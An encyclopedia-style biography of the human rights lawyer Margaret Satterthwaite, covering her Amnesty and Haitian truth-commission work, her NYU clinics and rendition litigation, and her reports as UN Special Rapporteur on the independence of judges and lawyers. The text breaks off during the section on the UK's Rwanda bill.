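# Margaret Satterthwaite: human rights lawyer, NYU professor and UN Special Rapporteur

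## Education and early human rights work, 1990 to 2003

Margaret Satterthwaite is an American human rights lawyer and a professor of clinical law at New York University (NYU), where she teaches partly by supervising students on real legal work. Since October 2022 she has also been the United Nations Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. She came to law after six years in human rights work.

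A Special Rapporteur is an independent, unpaid expert appointed by the Human Rights Council, a UN body of member states, to investigate and report on one subject or country. The expert's subject and powers are called a mandate. Satterthwaite's mandate concerns judicial independence, the freedom of judges to decide cases without pressure or interference from anyone, including government and business. In an interview about the post with Hulseman (2025), *Defending Justice in an Age of Autocracy*, she described judicial independence as first a right of everyone who may need an impartial court, with judges' own rights second.

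Satterthwaite first planned to teach literature. According to NYU Law's *Introducing Margaret Satterthwaite*, a magazine profile from her early years on the faculty, she entered Eugene Lang College, part of the New School in New York, a year early and earned a BA in literature and gender studies in 1990. She then worked as an editorial assistant at a publishing company in California and began a PhD in literature at the University of California, Santa Cruz. She left with a master's degree, dated 1995, because she had become more interested in human rights work. She had been active in Amnesty International since her student days in New York.

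### Amnesty International and persecution for sexual orientation

*Margaret L. Satterthwaite*, her profile at NYU's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, which she helps to direct, says that from 1990 to 1996 she co-founded and then directed a programme at Amnesty International USA on people persecuted for their sexual orientation. She told Hulseman that she ran it out of her home "before it existed", producing a quarterly newsletter at night while working other jobs to pay the rent. According to NYU Law, she moved to Washington in 1994 to direct the campaign. These accounts are consistent if a volunteer project of about 1990 had become an established programme by the time she moved.

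When she started, Amnesty would not campaign for the release of people jailed simply for being gay. Much of its work was for "prisoners of conscience", people imprisoned for their beliefs, colour, sex, ethnic origin, language or religion who had not used or advocated violence. Amnesty's groups "adopted" these prisoners and pressed governments to free them. The organisation's international council had declared in 1979 that persecuting people for their homosexuality violated their fundamental rights, but Amnesty began to campaign on the issue in earnest only in the early 1990s, according to *The Louder We Will Sing* (1999), a handbook for its members.

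Wockner (1991), in *Amnesty International to adopt gays and lesbians after 17 years of stalling*, described which gay prisoners Amnesty adopted in practice. It adopted those who had been speaking out for gay rights, because it could treat their cases as free speech cases, and those whom the prison was subjecting to "treatment" meant to make them heterosexual. It did not adopt people whom police had picked up in bar raids or whom courts had jailed under laws against gay sex. Danish members had first proposed a change in 1974, but sections in the Third World had blocked it, fearing that their societies were not ready. Amnesty International describes the dispute more mildly, saying that its culturally diverse membership disagreed about how far the organization could go while the reach of international human rights standards was still unclear.

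The council changed the policy at its 1991 meeting in Yokohama. Amnesty International's *Violations of the Human Rights of Homosexuals* (1994) says the organisation would call for the release of anyone imprisoned solely because of their homosexuality, including for sex in private between freely consenting adults, and for the repeal of laws that allowed such imprisonment. Calling for repeal mattered as much as calling for release, since it let Amnesty act where nobody was in prison. In July 1992 it wrote to the premier of Tasmania about a criminal code that still punished all sex between men, although the last charges under it dated from 1977. In Greece it took up the case of Irene Petropoulou, editor of a gay and lesbian magazine. A court had sentenced her to five months in prison because a comment in the classified pages asked why so many men wanted to write to lesbians. She was free pending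 appeal, and Amnesty said it would consider her a prisoner of conscience if she went to prison.

That 1994 compilation covers 24 countries, and much of it is about killing and torture, which Amnesty had always opposed whoever the victim was. One entry concerns Renildo José dos Santos, a Brazilian councillor who had reported death threats for years before armed men abducted and murdered him in March 1993. In February 1994, while Satterthwaite was with the programme, the American section launched its own report, *Breaking the Silence*. The launch included a statement, circulated by Amnesty International (1994), that homosexuals in many parts of the world lived in constant fear of government persecution.

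Satterthwaite told Hulseman that she had aimed to get the human rights movement to take on this work. She joined a campaign that was already sixteen years old, and the Yokohama vote came about a year later, so others deserve more of the credit for it. Her programme belongs mainly to the period after the vote, when Amnesty had a policy and needed members who would use it. By 1999, Amnesty International counted more than 20 national sections with networks or groups for such cases.

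In the same period, before she studied law, she was International Programs Coordinator at Street Law, an organisation that teaches people about law and human rights. According to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, she helped write courses in human rights and legal literacy (the ability of people without legal training to understand the law) and ran workshops for advocates and legal professionals.

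### Haiti's National Truth and Justice Commission, 1995

In 1995 the Haitian government hired Satterthwaite as an investigator for its National Truth and Justice Commission. A truth commission is a temporary official body that establishes what happened during a period of abuse but does not try anyone. Haiti's commission investigated the three years after 29 September 1991, when the army overthrew the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide. In *Situation of Human Rights in Haiti*, a report to the UN Commission on Human Rights, Dieng (1996) estimated that thousands of people had died, about 100,000 had been driven abroad, and another 300,000 had been driven from the capital into the countryside.

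Aristide returned in October 1994 to a country whose courts could not deal with this. Dieng found that the judiciary had "little or no real independence", that judges owed their posts to connections, and that they favored the highest bidder or whoever held the most power. Many judges had never been to law school. In the north, judges avoided cases about the coup years because they feared that the soldiers would come back. Of the country's 1,703 detainees, 1,504 were still awaiting trial in early September 1995.

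Aristide had asked a human rights centre in Montreal for a proposal in January 1994, while still in exile, and a decree of March 1995 set the commission's terms. Led by the Haitian sociologist Françoise Boucard, it had seven members, three of them chosen jointly with the UN and the Organization of American States. *Si m pa rele* (Commission Nationale de Vérité et de Justice, 1998), the published edition of its report, describes the commission's task as establishing the overall truth about the gravest violations and helping to reconcile Haitians, without ruling out prosecutions. The title is the first half of a Creole saying that CMI, a Norwegian research institute, translates as "If I do not cry out, I will suffocate."

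The commission trained 44 investigators and sent them into all nine of Haiti's departments, or provinces. (The summary in the United States Institute of Peace's *Truth Commission*, published in 1995, puts the number at 40.) They took complaints from 17 July to 31 August 1995, and longer in two departments where people were still queuing. The commission avoided a large publicity campaign because the perpetrators were free and witnesses were at risk. It relied on local human rights groups to spread the word, with invitations in Creole and French. Investigators used a standard form to record what had happened, what harm the victim had suffered and who was responsible. The form proved not detailed enough, for instance on the description of an attacker, and the commission had to send out further instructions.

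Satterthwaite told Hulseman that she joined a team of Haitian men (a lawyer, two assistants and a driver), and that the commission gave them a map of their province and a handheld radio for security. After driving over a range of mountains, they found that the radio did not work. For seven weeks they went from town to town, looking for victims of the regime and trying to win enough trust for people to talk. According to NYU Law, she also learned Creole. Bryant Freeman, who edited the published report and had trained UN observers in Haiti, wrote in its preface that foreign observers with only a minimal command of the language had been almost useless.

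The violations the teams documented were hard to count because one witness might describe abuses against several people, and each victim might have suffered several violations, on different dates and by different perpetrators. Ball and Spirer (2000), in *The Haitian National Commission for Truth and Justice*, explain how the database kept these details separate, so that it recorded who had done what to whom without adding ambiguity. From 5,453 interviews, the analysts identified 8,667 victims and 18,629 violations, a little over two per victim. The commission's report mentions about 7,000 complaints, but the statistics are based on the 5,453 interviews. Detention and torture far outnumbered killings. The Haitian army, acting alone, committed most of the violations for which witnesses could identify a perpetrator, but the largest group of violations was those for which they could identify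 no one.

People who come forward to testify are not a random sample, so Ball and Spirer tested how much this distorted the data. They compared monthly changes in reported killings with the monthly number of bodies at the university hospital's morgue, which other researchers had counted separately. The two series were closely correlated, at 0.865, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is good evidence that the testimony accurately reflected the timing of the repression, but it does not help establish the total number of killings. The Ouest department was also underrepresented, with about a third of Haiti's people but 18 per cent of the interviews.

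Naming suspects raised a different problem, because they had had no chance to answer the accusations. The Commission Nationale de Vérité et de Justice graded its evidence on a scale borrowed from El Salvador's truth commission. Evidence was "sufficient" if more facts supported a conclusion than opposed it, "substantial" if the facts supported it solidly, and "conclusive" if they left no room for any other conclusion. The commission named a suspect only if the evidence was substantial or conclusive. It gave the list to the government for prosecution, and the list was to stay confidential until the authorities had acted.

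Boucard handed over the report on 5 February 1996, two days before Aristide left office, and the next government released 75 copies. A second edition came out in French, which, as USIP points out, most Haitians cannot read. Ball and Spirer also complain that in the last stage the commissioners discarded almost all of the field investigators' regional analysis and replaced it with a chronology of the regime. They defend the quality of the interviews and warn readers not to judge the fieldwork by the official report. Ball is not a neutral source, since he had advised the commission on its data.

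Human Rights Watch (1996) found that scores of victims who had testified to the commission or to other bodies wrongly assumed that their cases would be investigated further and their abusers punished. A few trials followed. In November 2000 a court convicted more than fifty defendants over a massacre at Raboteau, which the commission had investigated in depth, but in 2005 Haiti's Supreme Court reversed the sentences of fifteen of them. USIP records that the government used the commission's report to screen recruits to the new police, but *Le Monde diplomatique*, which Ball and Spirer quote, reported in 1998 that former perpetrators were serving in that force.

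Satterthwaite told Hulseman that Haiti was the first place where she had watched a human rights lawyer at work on the ground, and that the Haitian lawyer on her team had skills she wanted and lacked. She had given NYU Law much the same account nearly two decades earlier, so she is less likely to have tidied it up for a UN audience. She also learned in Haiti that people without a law degree can do highly technical justice work, as she had just done. Her later interest in judges may also date from this period, since about 39 of the 47 pages of recommendations in the commission's report concern the reform of judicial institutions, but her own explanation is narrower.

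### Law school, clerkships and the UN, 1996 to 2003

Satterthwaite attended NYU School of Law on a Root-Tilden-Kern scholarship, which the school awards to students who intend to work in public service. She spent one summer representing Haitian asylum-seekers and another working for a human rights organisation in Port-au-Prince. She graduated magna cum laude with a JD in 1999.

She then clerked for Betty Fletcher, a judge on the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Clerks research cases for a judge and help draft opinions. The following year she held a fellowship at the Lawyers Committee for Human Rights, now Human Rights First, where, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, she worked on emergency law and collusion in Northern Ireland. Emergency law meant the special powers of arrest, detention and trial without a jury that Britain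 had introduced during the conflict, and collusion meant secret cooperation between members of the security forces and paramilitary groups. Both raised the question of whether the law still bound a state that said it was under threat, which she returned to in her work on counter-terrorism.

In 2002 she clerked at the International Court of Justice in The Hague, which decides disputes between states. She then worked as a human rights consultant for the United Nations Development Fund for Women (UNIFEM) in 2002 and 2003. According to NYU Law, her interest in women who migrate for work began with that job, and in 2005 she published an article on how these women could use human rights law. NYU hired her in 2003.

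Alongside these posts and later ones, she has served several organisations as an adviser or board member. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice lists Amnesty International USA, Digital Democracy, the Global Initiative for Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (GI-ESCR), Haiti Corps and the International Justice Resource Center, but does not specify which roles were board seats. *Margaret Satterthwaite*, a 2019 speaker's biography from the Robert L. Bernstein Institute for Human Rights, places her on the boards of Digital Democracy and GI-ESCR at that time. She later chaired GI-ESCR's board, and the organisation's *New Special Rapporteur on the Independence of Judges and Lawyers* thanks her as its former chair on her appointment to the UN post. There is no good evidence that she chaired any of the other boards. At Amnesty International USA, she also co-founded and directed the programme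 on sexual orientation.

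## Teaching and research at New York University

NYU hired Satterthwaite in 2003 as research director of its Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, which brings together the law school's teaching, research and publishing on international human rights. She joined the full-time faculty in January 2006. By the end of 2007 she was one of the center's two faculty directors.

Satterthwaite did much of her teaching in the International Human Rights Clinic, which had become the Global Justice Clinic by 2011. In a law clinic, students do real legal work for clients under a professor's supervision. Her students worked on cases that lasted far longer than their time at the school.

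### Men held in the CIA's secret prisons

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA moved terrorism suspects between its own secret prisons, known as black sites, and the prisons of cooperating governments. These transfers became known as extraordinary rendition. Abebe (2024) writes in *Extraordinary rendition and extraterritorial reach of the African human rights system* that the term has no agreed definition, and quotes several, including Satterthwaite's. She defines it as transferring someone to a country where they risk torture, without a legal proceeding in which they could challenge the transfer. Earlier "renditions" also bypassed extradition law, but they were meant to bring suspects before a court.

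The clinic has represented two Yemeni survivors of the programme, Mohamed Bashmilah and Mohammed al-Asad, since 2006. According to the timeline in The Rendition Project's *Mohamed Bashmilah*, Jordan's intelligence service detained Bashmilah in Amman on 21 October 2003, and he was flown to Afghanistan five days later. The CIA held him there in a site called the Dark Prison, and then in a second site, probably in or near Afghanistan, until it sent him to Yemen in May 2005. Yemen kept him in prison until March 2006. Clinic staff wrote in 2020 in Just Security's *Two Regional Human Rights Tribunals Forge Ahead Despite Trump’s Attacks* that the Jordanians had tortured him into a false confession. The US Senate's intelligence committee found that the CIA had detained him wrongfully.

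The clinic helped Bashmilah make his own account public. In December 2007 the center published *Surviving the Darkness*, a shortened version of his declaration that staff and students had prepared. In 2006 President George W. Bush had admitted that the secret prisons existed and said that fourteen prisoners had gone to Guantánamo Bay. He did not say what had happened to the others, so released prisoners were among the few people who could describe it.

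The clinic also joined a lawsuit on 1 August 2007, according to a press release from the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had brought the suit in California for Bashmilah and four other men against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary that had provided services for the CIA's flights. The plaintiffs chose a private company because they expected the government to plead state secrets, a privilege that allows it to withhold evidence for national security reasons. The government intervened anyway and argued that the very subject of the case was secret.

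The trial court dismissed the case. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court where Satterthwaite had clerked, revived it, but a larger panel reinstated the dismissal. Judge Michael Hawkins and four colleagues dissented, arguing that courts should apply the privilege as narrowly as possible because governments can use it to hide their own misconduct. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

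Four of the men then took their case to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights in Washington, which can examine complaints against the United States. The 2011 complaint, *Petition Alleging Violations of the Human Rights of Binyam Mohamed*, by Watt, Wizner and colleagues, lists Satterthwaite and two law students among the counsel. Nearly nine years later, the Commission released its decision to hear the case. It found that the men had no effective remedy in American courts and that the United States must respect the rights of people under its control even when they are abroad.

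In the ACLU press release *Survivors of U.S. Torture and Rendition to be Heard Before International Tribunal*, Satterthwaite said the decision showed that the United States "is not above the law". Her claim was premature, since the Inter-American Commission had agreed only to consider whether the United States had violated the men's rights. In March 2022 the ACLU still listed the case as active.

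### Al-Asad v. Djibouti

Al-Asad had to prove which country he had been in. He had lived in Tanzania since 1985 and had used forged papers to stay there and do business. By his account, two men seized him at his home in Dar es Salaam on 26 December 2003, and a small plane took him to a place where he spent two weeks in isolation. Interrogators asked about terrorism and about an Islamic foundation that had rented offices from him. Men in balaclavas then stripped and chained him and put him on a plane to the first of three more secret prisons. The United States sent him to Yemen in 2005, where he pleaded guilty to forging travel documents. No one ever charged him with a terrorist offence.

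In December 2009 the clinic and INTERIGHTS, a human rights law organisation, filed a complaint against Djibouti with the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. They asked for compensation, a public inquiry, and a report on how Djibouti would oversee foreign intelligence services on its territory. Satterthwaite argued the case with Judy Oder of INTERIGHTS in Banjul, the Gambia, in November 2013. In a post about the hearing, she and three of her students, including Moore and Raveh, wrote that the case was the first of its kind in the African human rights system.

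In 2014 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled the complaint in *Mohammed Abdullah Saleh Al-Asad v. The Republic of Djibouti* inadmissible. At the admissibility stage, a complainant needs only preliminary evidence on some questions, because the Commission will return to them later. It would not return to the question of where al-Asad had been, so he had to prove this conclusively at the outset.

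His evidence was circumstantial, and the African Commission found a problem with almost every piece of it:

- A Tanzanian immigration official had sworn that Tanzania deported him to Djibouti, but the signature on the departure card was plainly not his.
- Djibouti said that the aircraft named on the card could not fly that far without stopping, and at the hearing al-Asad's side did not dispute this.
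- He remembered an earthquake, and seismologists had recorded one centred on Djibouti on 4 January 2004. Djibouti replied that people in neighbouring countries could have felt it too.
- He believed that he had been at Camp Lemonnier, an American base, but he recalled a drive of 20 to 30 minutes from the plane, and the base is right beside the airport.
- He had seen a picture of a man labelled "Ismail", apparently Djibouti's president. The African Commission doubted that an American base would display one.

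The African Commission accepted that Djibouti had taken part in the rendition programme, but was not convinced that al-Asad had been there rather than in Somalia, Ethiopia or Kenya. This was a very demanding test for a man whose captors had blindfolded him so that he would not know where he was. The Commission acknowledged that direct evidence of secret operations is hard to get, but would not rely on circumstantial evidence that fitted several countries.

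In December 2014 the clinic asked the African Commission to review its decision against al-Asad. CGLJ's *Extraordinary Rendition Victim Seeks Reconsideration from ACHPR in Djibouti Complaint* lists the new evidence, which included proof that the aircraft could reach Djibouti without stopping, and news reports, based on leaks from the Senate committee's report on CIA torture, that Djibouti had hosted a secret detention site. The article discloses that Satterthwaite sat on the advisory board of the International Justice Resource Center, which published it. In NYU School of Law's *Global Justice Clinic seeks review of extraordinary rendition case* (2014), she said that the leaks strongly supported al-Asad's case and that the Commission's decision showed how urgent it was to release the Senate report itself.

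The review succeeded, and in 2016 the African Commission found the complaint admissible. It held another hearing in May 2018 but then put off its decision several times, and had published none by the time the clinic's staff wrote about the case in 2020. They pointed out that the African Commission publishes only final decisions, so its website gave the impression that al-Asad had simply lost. By then they believed that he had been held in a Djiboutian prison in the capital. That would explain both the drive and the president's picture, which had counted against him when he said he was at the American base.

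Even the 2014 ruling has had some influence. Abebe cites it as recognising that African states can have human rights duties outside their borders when they control a territory or a person there. It is not a strong precedent on that point, because the African Commission mentioned the principle only in passing and declined to elaborate. It more clearly rejected Djibouti's argument that the Commission could not hear the case without also judging the United States, which was not a party. It said that another country's involvement does not excuse a state from answering for its own part in alleged torture.

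### Gold mining in Haiti

Satterthwaite's clinic has also worked in Haiti, where she took testimony in 1995. Since 2013 it has worked with Haitian organisations that oppose metal mining. American and Canadian companies held mining permits in the country, and the World Bank was helping the government draft a new mining law.

On 7 January 2015 a group of Haitian organisations, Kolektif Jistis Min an Ayiti (the Haiti Mining Justice Collective), and communities affected by mining complained to the World Bank's Inspection Panel, an independent office that hears from people who say a Bank project has harmed or may harm them. The communities said the Bank had not respected their rights to information and participation, and they feared environmental damage and further abuses. The clinic and Accountability Counsel, a non-governmental organisation, represented many of the communities. According to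 the complaint, *Request for Inspection*, they did so under signed agreements with local coordinating committees, so the lawyers answered to identifiable clients.

The panel refused to register the complaint a month later, on 6 February. Accountability Counsel's *World Bank Refuses to Consider Haitian Communities’ Complaint about New Mining Law* notes that the panel nevertheless called the concerns "serious and legitimate". More than 80 organisations later signed a letter asking for the Bank to be held accountable, according to FIDH's *Haitian mining sector*. Haiti's parliament, which had objected to how the government was developing the industry, had meanwhile been dissolved. In a statement from the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, Satterthwaite asked the Bank to support a moratorium on mining until after a national debate. She warned that the government might pass the law by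 decree, opening the country to gold mining without its people's consent.

At the end of 2015 the clinic published *Byen Konte, Mal Kalkile*, a report on gold exploration and its risks. The draft law reached parliament in 2017 but had still not passed by April 2023, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (2023). The center attributed the delay to Haiti's political crisis and thought that gang violence, disease and hunger would also hold back Newmont, an American company planning open-pit mines. The communities had so far avoided industrial gold mining, but there is little sign that the complaint was the reason.

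### Research on evidence, trauma and counter-terrorism

Satterthwaite's research has often examined the evidence human rights advocates use. Much of her earlier work concerned indicators, which are numbers used to measure how far a state complies with rights. In 2009 she and AnnJanette Rosga published *The Trust in Indicators*. She later wrote with Inga Winkler and Catarina de Albuquerque about monitoring equality in water, sanitation and hygiene around the world. The choice of indicator matters here because the share of a country's households with safe water can rise while the poorest households gain nothing. A government that reports only the national figure will then appear to be making progress for everyone.

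Her other collaborations have applied social science to human rights work. With Justin Simeone she wrote about using social science methods in fact-finding. The witnesses who came forward to the Haitian truth commission, for example, were not a random sample, which is one of the problems these methods address. With Enrico Bertini, Oded Nov and others, she studied whether presenting data visually can change people's opinions, which matters to advocates because they need to persuade people as well as get the facts right.

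She has also written a series of articles on trauma and resilience among human rights workers. Her interests include vicarious trauma, the psychological harm that can come from exposure to other people's trauma. Clinic students who work on testimony like Bashmilah's also face this risk.

Her work on detention was part of a wider interest in counter-terrorism. She edited *Gender, National Security, and Counter-Terrorism* (2013) with Jayne Huckerby, with whom she had directed the clinic's work on the Jeppesen case. She also edited *Human Rights Advocacy Stories* (2009) with Deena Hurwitz and Douglas Ford.

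According to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, she has also been a consultant to international bodies, including the World Health Organization and the World Bank, whose role in Haiti her clinic challenged. Before she became a UN Special Rapporteur herself, she advised two others, on human rights in counter-terrorism and on safe drinking water and sanitation. In 2009 she received an award as a Pioneer of Justice and Equality for Women and the Law. For her teaching she received NYU's Podell award in 2011 and the law school alumni association's award in 2014.

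### Legal empowerment and a new clinic

Legal empowerment means helping people without legal training to understand, use and shape the law. Lawyers who take this approach still argue cases, but they also share their knowledge, work with trained advocates who are not lawyers, and give the people affected a central role in seeking a remedy. According to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, the Global Justice Clinic chooses projects where it can support local expertise without displacing it. The clinic works in Haiti, Guyana and Zimbabwe, and with "jailhouse lawyers", prisoners who do legal work for themselves and others.

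The idea is also central to the Robert and Helen Bernstein Institute for Human Rights at NYU, where Satterthwaite is faculty director. NYU School of Law's *Empowering and Protecting Justice Defenders* argues that justice systems become stronger and more resilient when they involve people they have often excluded. But the Haitian complaint shows that knowing how to use the law is of limited value if the institution in charge will not consider the case. The communities had organised themselves, found lawyers and used the procedure the World Bank provided, and the panel still declined to hear them.

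Satterthwaite's present clinic combines this interest with the subject of her UN mandate. A 2022 biography from the Robert L. Bernstein Institute for Human Rights describes her as director of the Global Justice Clinic, but by 2024 she was directing a new clinic, the Legal Empowerment and Judicial Independence Clinic. The Global Justice Clinic continued with Ellie Happel as interim director. Satterthwaite probably moved because of her UN appointment in October 2022, since the new clinic's work closely matches the mandate.

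Satterthwaite teaches the Legal Empowerment and Judicial Independence Clinic with Katarina Sydow. The version for JD students, those taking the standard American law degree, lasts a year and admits at most ten, according to NYU School of Law's *Legal Empowerment and Judicial Independence Clinic*. Students spend at least sixteen hours a week on fieldwork, which includes verifying reports of attacks on judges, lawyers and community advocates. They have also researched corporate influence on courts, the independence of Indigenous justice systems, and the use of artificial intelligence in judicial decisions. For the research on Indigenous justice, some travelled to Mexico with Satterthwaite to meet experts.

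## Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers

The Human Rights Council appointed Satterthwaite Special Rapporteur on 7 October 2022. The group that recommended her praised her "clear vision and novel ideas for the further development of the mandate", according to NYU Law's *UN Human Rights Council appoints Margaret Satterthwaite ’99 as a special rapporteur*. She has continued the office's original task of defending judges and lawyers against interference, and has also asked whom the courts serve.

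### Powers and limits of the office

The UN Commission on Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council later replaced, created the post in 1994 because attacks on judges, lawyers and court officials were increasing and seemed to accompany other human rights violations. The Special Rapporteur investigates serious allegations, records attacks and progress, and recommends ways to improve judicial systems. The last task is open-ended, and Satterthwaite has relied on it to take up subjects that a narrower reading would exclude.

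Her basic tool is the communication, a letter to a government about an alleged violation or a draft law. The UN normally keeps a letter about an alleged violation confidential for 60 days so that the government can reply, then publishes it. Governments can ignore these letters. Rwanda's government did not reply in time when several UN experts wrote in April 2024 about two prosecuted journalists, according to the UN Special Rapporteur on Human Rights Defenders' *Rwanda* (2024).

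Country visits allow a closer look but require the government's consent. Satterthwaite presented her findings on Montenegro and Mongolia in June 2024, according to the Geneva Centre's *Interactive dialogue with the Special Rapporteur* (2024). She visited Chile that summer and Guatemala in May 2025. Tunisia had agreed to a visit for 2023, but two years later she was still hoping to confirm a date. By then a cash shortage at the UN had also postponed some experts' visits, according to the Geneva Centre's *Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur* (2025).

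She also writes two thematic reports a year, one for the Human Rights Council in Geneva and one for the General Assembly in New York.

Nothing Satterthwaite writes as Special Rapporteur is binding on states. The UN Human Rights Council's *Mandate of Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers* (2023), the resolution that extended the office in July 2023, only "urged" governments to cooperate with her, answer her letters without undue delay, and consider accepting her visits and recommendations. Member states adopted it without a vote, which was easier because it committed them to little.

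That resolution extended the office for three years, to the summer of 2026. *Human Rights Council concludes its 62nd session with action on country crises* (Velez, 2026) reports that the Council took further action on the independence of judges and lawyers at the session that ended that July. The Council's rules separately limit each thematic expert to two three-year terms. Satterthwaite was still in office on 19 November 2026, when she met the president of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, according to the ECHR's *Visit by the UN Special Rapporteur* (2026). She must therefore be in her second term, which can last until the autumn of 2028 at the latest.

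### Whom the courts serve

Satterthwaite set out her programme in April 2023. In *Reimagining justice*, Satterthwaite (2023) argued that a justice system should learn from the people it serves worst. She cited estimates by the Task Force on Justice, a group of experts, that 1.5 billion people had legal problems they could not solve and that 253 million lived in extreme injustice, including slavery and statelessness. Lawyers are scarcest where such problems are most severe, and even where lawyers are available, many people cannot afford them.

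Her remedy was for legal systems to use trained laypeople as well as lawyers, much as health systems use nurses and community health workers as well as doctors. Although her office exists partly to protect lawyers, she criticised them for too often shutting such people out. But she wanted any expansion to be careful and to preserve lawyers' special role.

She also gave the wider programme a legal basis. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds most states, guarantees a hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal. The committee that monitors the treaty treats this as an absolute right. Satterthwaite argued that it includes access to a court free of racism, gender discrimination and other systemic bias. Her reading fits the requirement of impartiality, which prejudice against a whole group violates, better than the requirement of independence, since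 a court can be free of outside pressure and still be prejudiced. Her argument is weaker when the obstacle is the price of a lawyer or the distance to the courthouse.

The programme was very broad, with eleven priority challenges ranging from the climate crisis to the conduct of prosecutors. Its modest recommendations were that states protect judges and lawyers, answer her letters and let her visit. She named five possible subjects for later reports and had covered three of them by June 2026: business influence, Indigenous justice and artificial intelligence. She had not yet devoted a report to the other two, the independence of refugee and immigration judges and inequality within legal systems.

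Satterthwaite's first report to the General Assembly, *Independence of judges and lawyers* (2023), was on legal empowerment. A year later, she asked states to remove legal obstacles for community justice workers, recognise them as human rights defenders, and fund their work without controlling it.

### Political pressure and private wealth

In 2024, people in more than 60 countries were due to vote. Satterthwaite's June report that year was about elected leaders who weaken democracy gradually instead of by a coup. Satterthwaite (2024), in *Safeguarding the independence of judicial systems*, argued that these leaders target courts because courts settle election disputes and hold officials to the law. She sorted their methods into three groups:

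- They capture or curb institutions. In her first report she had given examples such as packing or shrinking the highest court and forcing judges into early retirement.
- They turn the justice system on its own members, through prosecutions, disciplinary cases and disbarment.
- They attack people directly. In Poland, a foundation created by the ruling party and a state-owned company ran a campaign in 2017 that depicted judges as enemies of the people. In Eswatini, someone murdered the lawyer Thulani Maseko at home in front of his family.

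Leaders who do this often say that unelected judges are thwarting the will of the people. Satterthwaite replied that legal limits keep officials answerable after an election and protect people the majority might overlook or persecute. She mainly recommended that independent judicial councils, not politicians, appoint and promote judges. She also recommended that a body made up mostly of judges discipline them.

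This would make political interference harder, but it could also strengthen the complaint that judges are a remote elite, because it moves control of the courts further from voters. Satterthwaite's other proposals partly address that problem. She wanted courts to publish readable summaries of their judgments, stream hearings online and become more diverse, to give the public more reason to defend them.

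Her next report, *Justice is not for sale* (Satterthwaite, 2024), offered a working definition of "improper economic influence" as companies or very rich people using economic power in a way that improperly influences the courts, or may appear to. They appear to do this to exploit the justice system for their own aims, and it systematically distorts processes that are meant to be fair. Their methods, such as sponsoring conferences for judges, may be legal.

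One of her two main examples was the selection of judges. In Guatemala, people seeking seats on the commissions that nominate judges hold rallies and hand out promotional goods. These campaigns are expensive, and business interests can reportedly gain influence by funding them. This complicates her June proposal, because bodies meant to keep politics out of appointments can give wealthy interests a say in them. Satterthwaite acknowledged that every selection method has weaknesses. She still favoured independent councils, but with clear criteria for their non-judicial members and rules on lobbying them.

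Her other main example was the SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, which a company or wealthy person brings to silence critics. It can work even if it fails in court, because the defendant has to find a lawyer, miss work and live with the risk of ruinous damages. Satterthwaite asked states to let judges dismiss such cases early, to make claimants show why a case should proceed, and to penalise those who abuse the courts. She also wanted them to decriminalise defamation.

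The definition is the weakest part of the report. Satterthwaite found that some laws against SLAPPs fail because they require proof of an improper motive, which judges are reluctant to find at an early stage. Her own definition also depends on purpose, though only "apparent" purpose. It would be hard to use as a legal test, but it may help a government look for weaknesses in its own system. She described the report as a wake-up call, not an exhaustive study.

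### Indigenous justice and the appointment of judges

The June 2025 report dealt with Indigenous justice systems, which many states do not recognise. To prepare it, Satterthwaite and some of her students visited tribal courts in Oklahoma. Judge Gregory Bigler became "like a mentor for the whole process", she said in NYU Law's *Margaret Satterthwaite ’99 honored with Judicial Independence Award* (2025). She argued that Indigenous peoples' right to self-determination includes running their own independent justice systems. She said states should recognise these systems, stop prosecuting Indigenous authorities for doing their jobs, and coordinate with them as equals.

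She gave two reasons why Indigenous justice was within her mandate. The first was that she must respond to attacks on judges and others who work in justice, and Indigenous authorities are under attack. The second was that she must suggest improvements to judicial systems, and recognising Indigenous justice would give more people access to a remedy. The second reason is stronger, because the first assumes that Indigenous authorities count as judges, which some states deny.

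Satterthwaite also told the Council that studies had found less crime, more durable settlements and greater biodiversity on lands where Indigenous law applies freely. Those findings alone do not show that the law is the cause, since such lands may differ from others in other ways.

Several governments were worried about human rights within these systems. Ghana, speaking for the African states, supported the right to customary justice but said it must respect equality and non-discrimination. Malawi asked how states could integrate traditional courts while meeting their human rights obligations. Bolivia, by contrast, rejected the idea that Indigenous systems are more likely than ordinary courts to violate rights. In her closing remarks, Satterthwaite called for coordination based on equality and mutual respect. This is a sensible start, but it leaves open which court's decision should prevail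 if, for example, a customary ruling denies a woman her inheritance.

In June 2026 she returned to judicial appointments and proposed a set of principles for choosing judges. The International Development Law Organization's statement *Interactive dialogue with the Special Rapporteur* (2026) lists the safeguards as merit, integrity, transparency, diversity and independent selection. According to Mink's *The Special Rapporteur on the Independence of Judges Proposes Principles* (2026), she mainly asked states to compare their own systems with these principles and look for gaps. Both of her 2024 reports had identified appointments as a way for outsiders to gain control of the courts, so the same safeguards could help against both politicians and wealthy interests.

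The European Union agreed that selection should follow objective criteria set in advance. Its *HRC62* (2026) also called for effective ways to challenge irregularities. Satterthwaite presented a paper at the same session on "instrumentalization", the misuse of justice systems for political, economic or punitive ends.

### The letter on Britain's Rwanda bill

In November 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the government's plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda was unlawful. Rwanda had a record of returning people to countries where they were in danger, so the court did not consider it safe. The two governments signed a new treaty on 5 December, and the British government introduced a bill requiring officials and judges to "conclusively treat" Rwanda as a safe country.

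Satterthwaite wrote to the British government about the bill on 21 February 2024 with Siobhán Mullally and Gehad Madi, the Special Rapporteurs on trafficking and on migrants' rights. Letters about draft laws can be published without a 60-day wait, and the experts made their objection public on 1 March, three days before the bill's next stage in the House of Lords.

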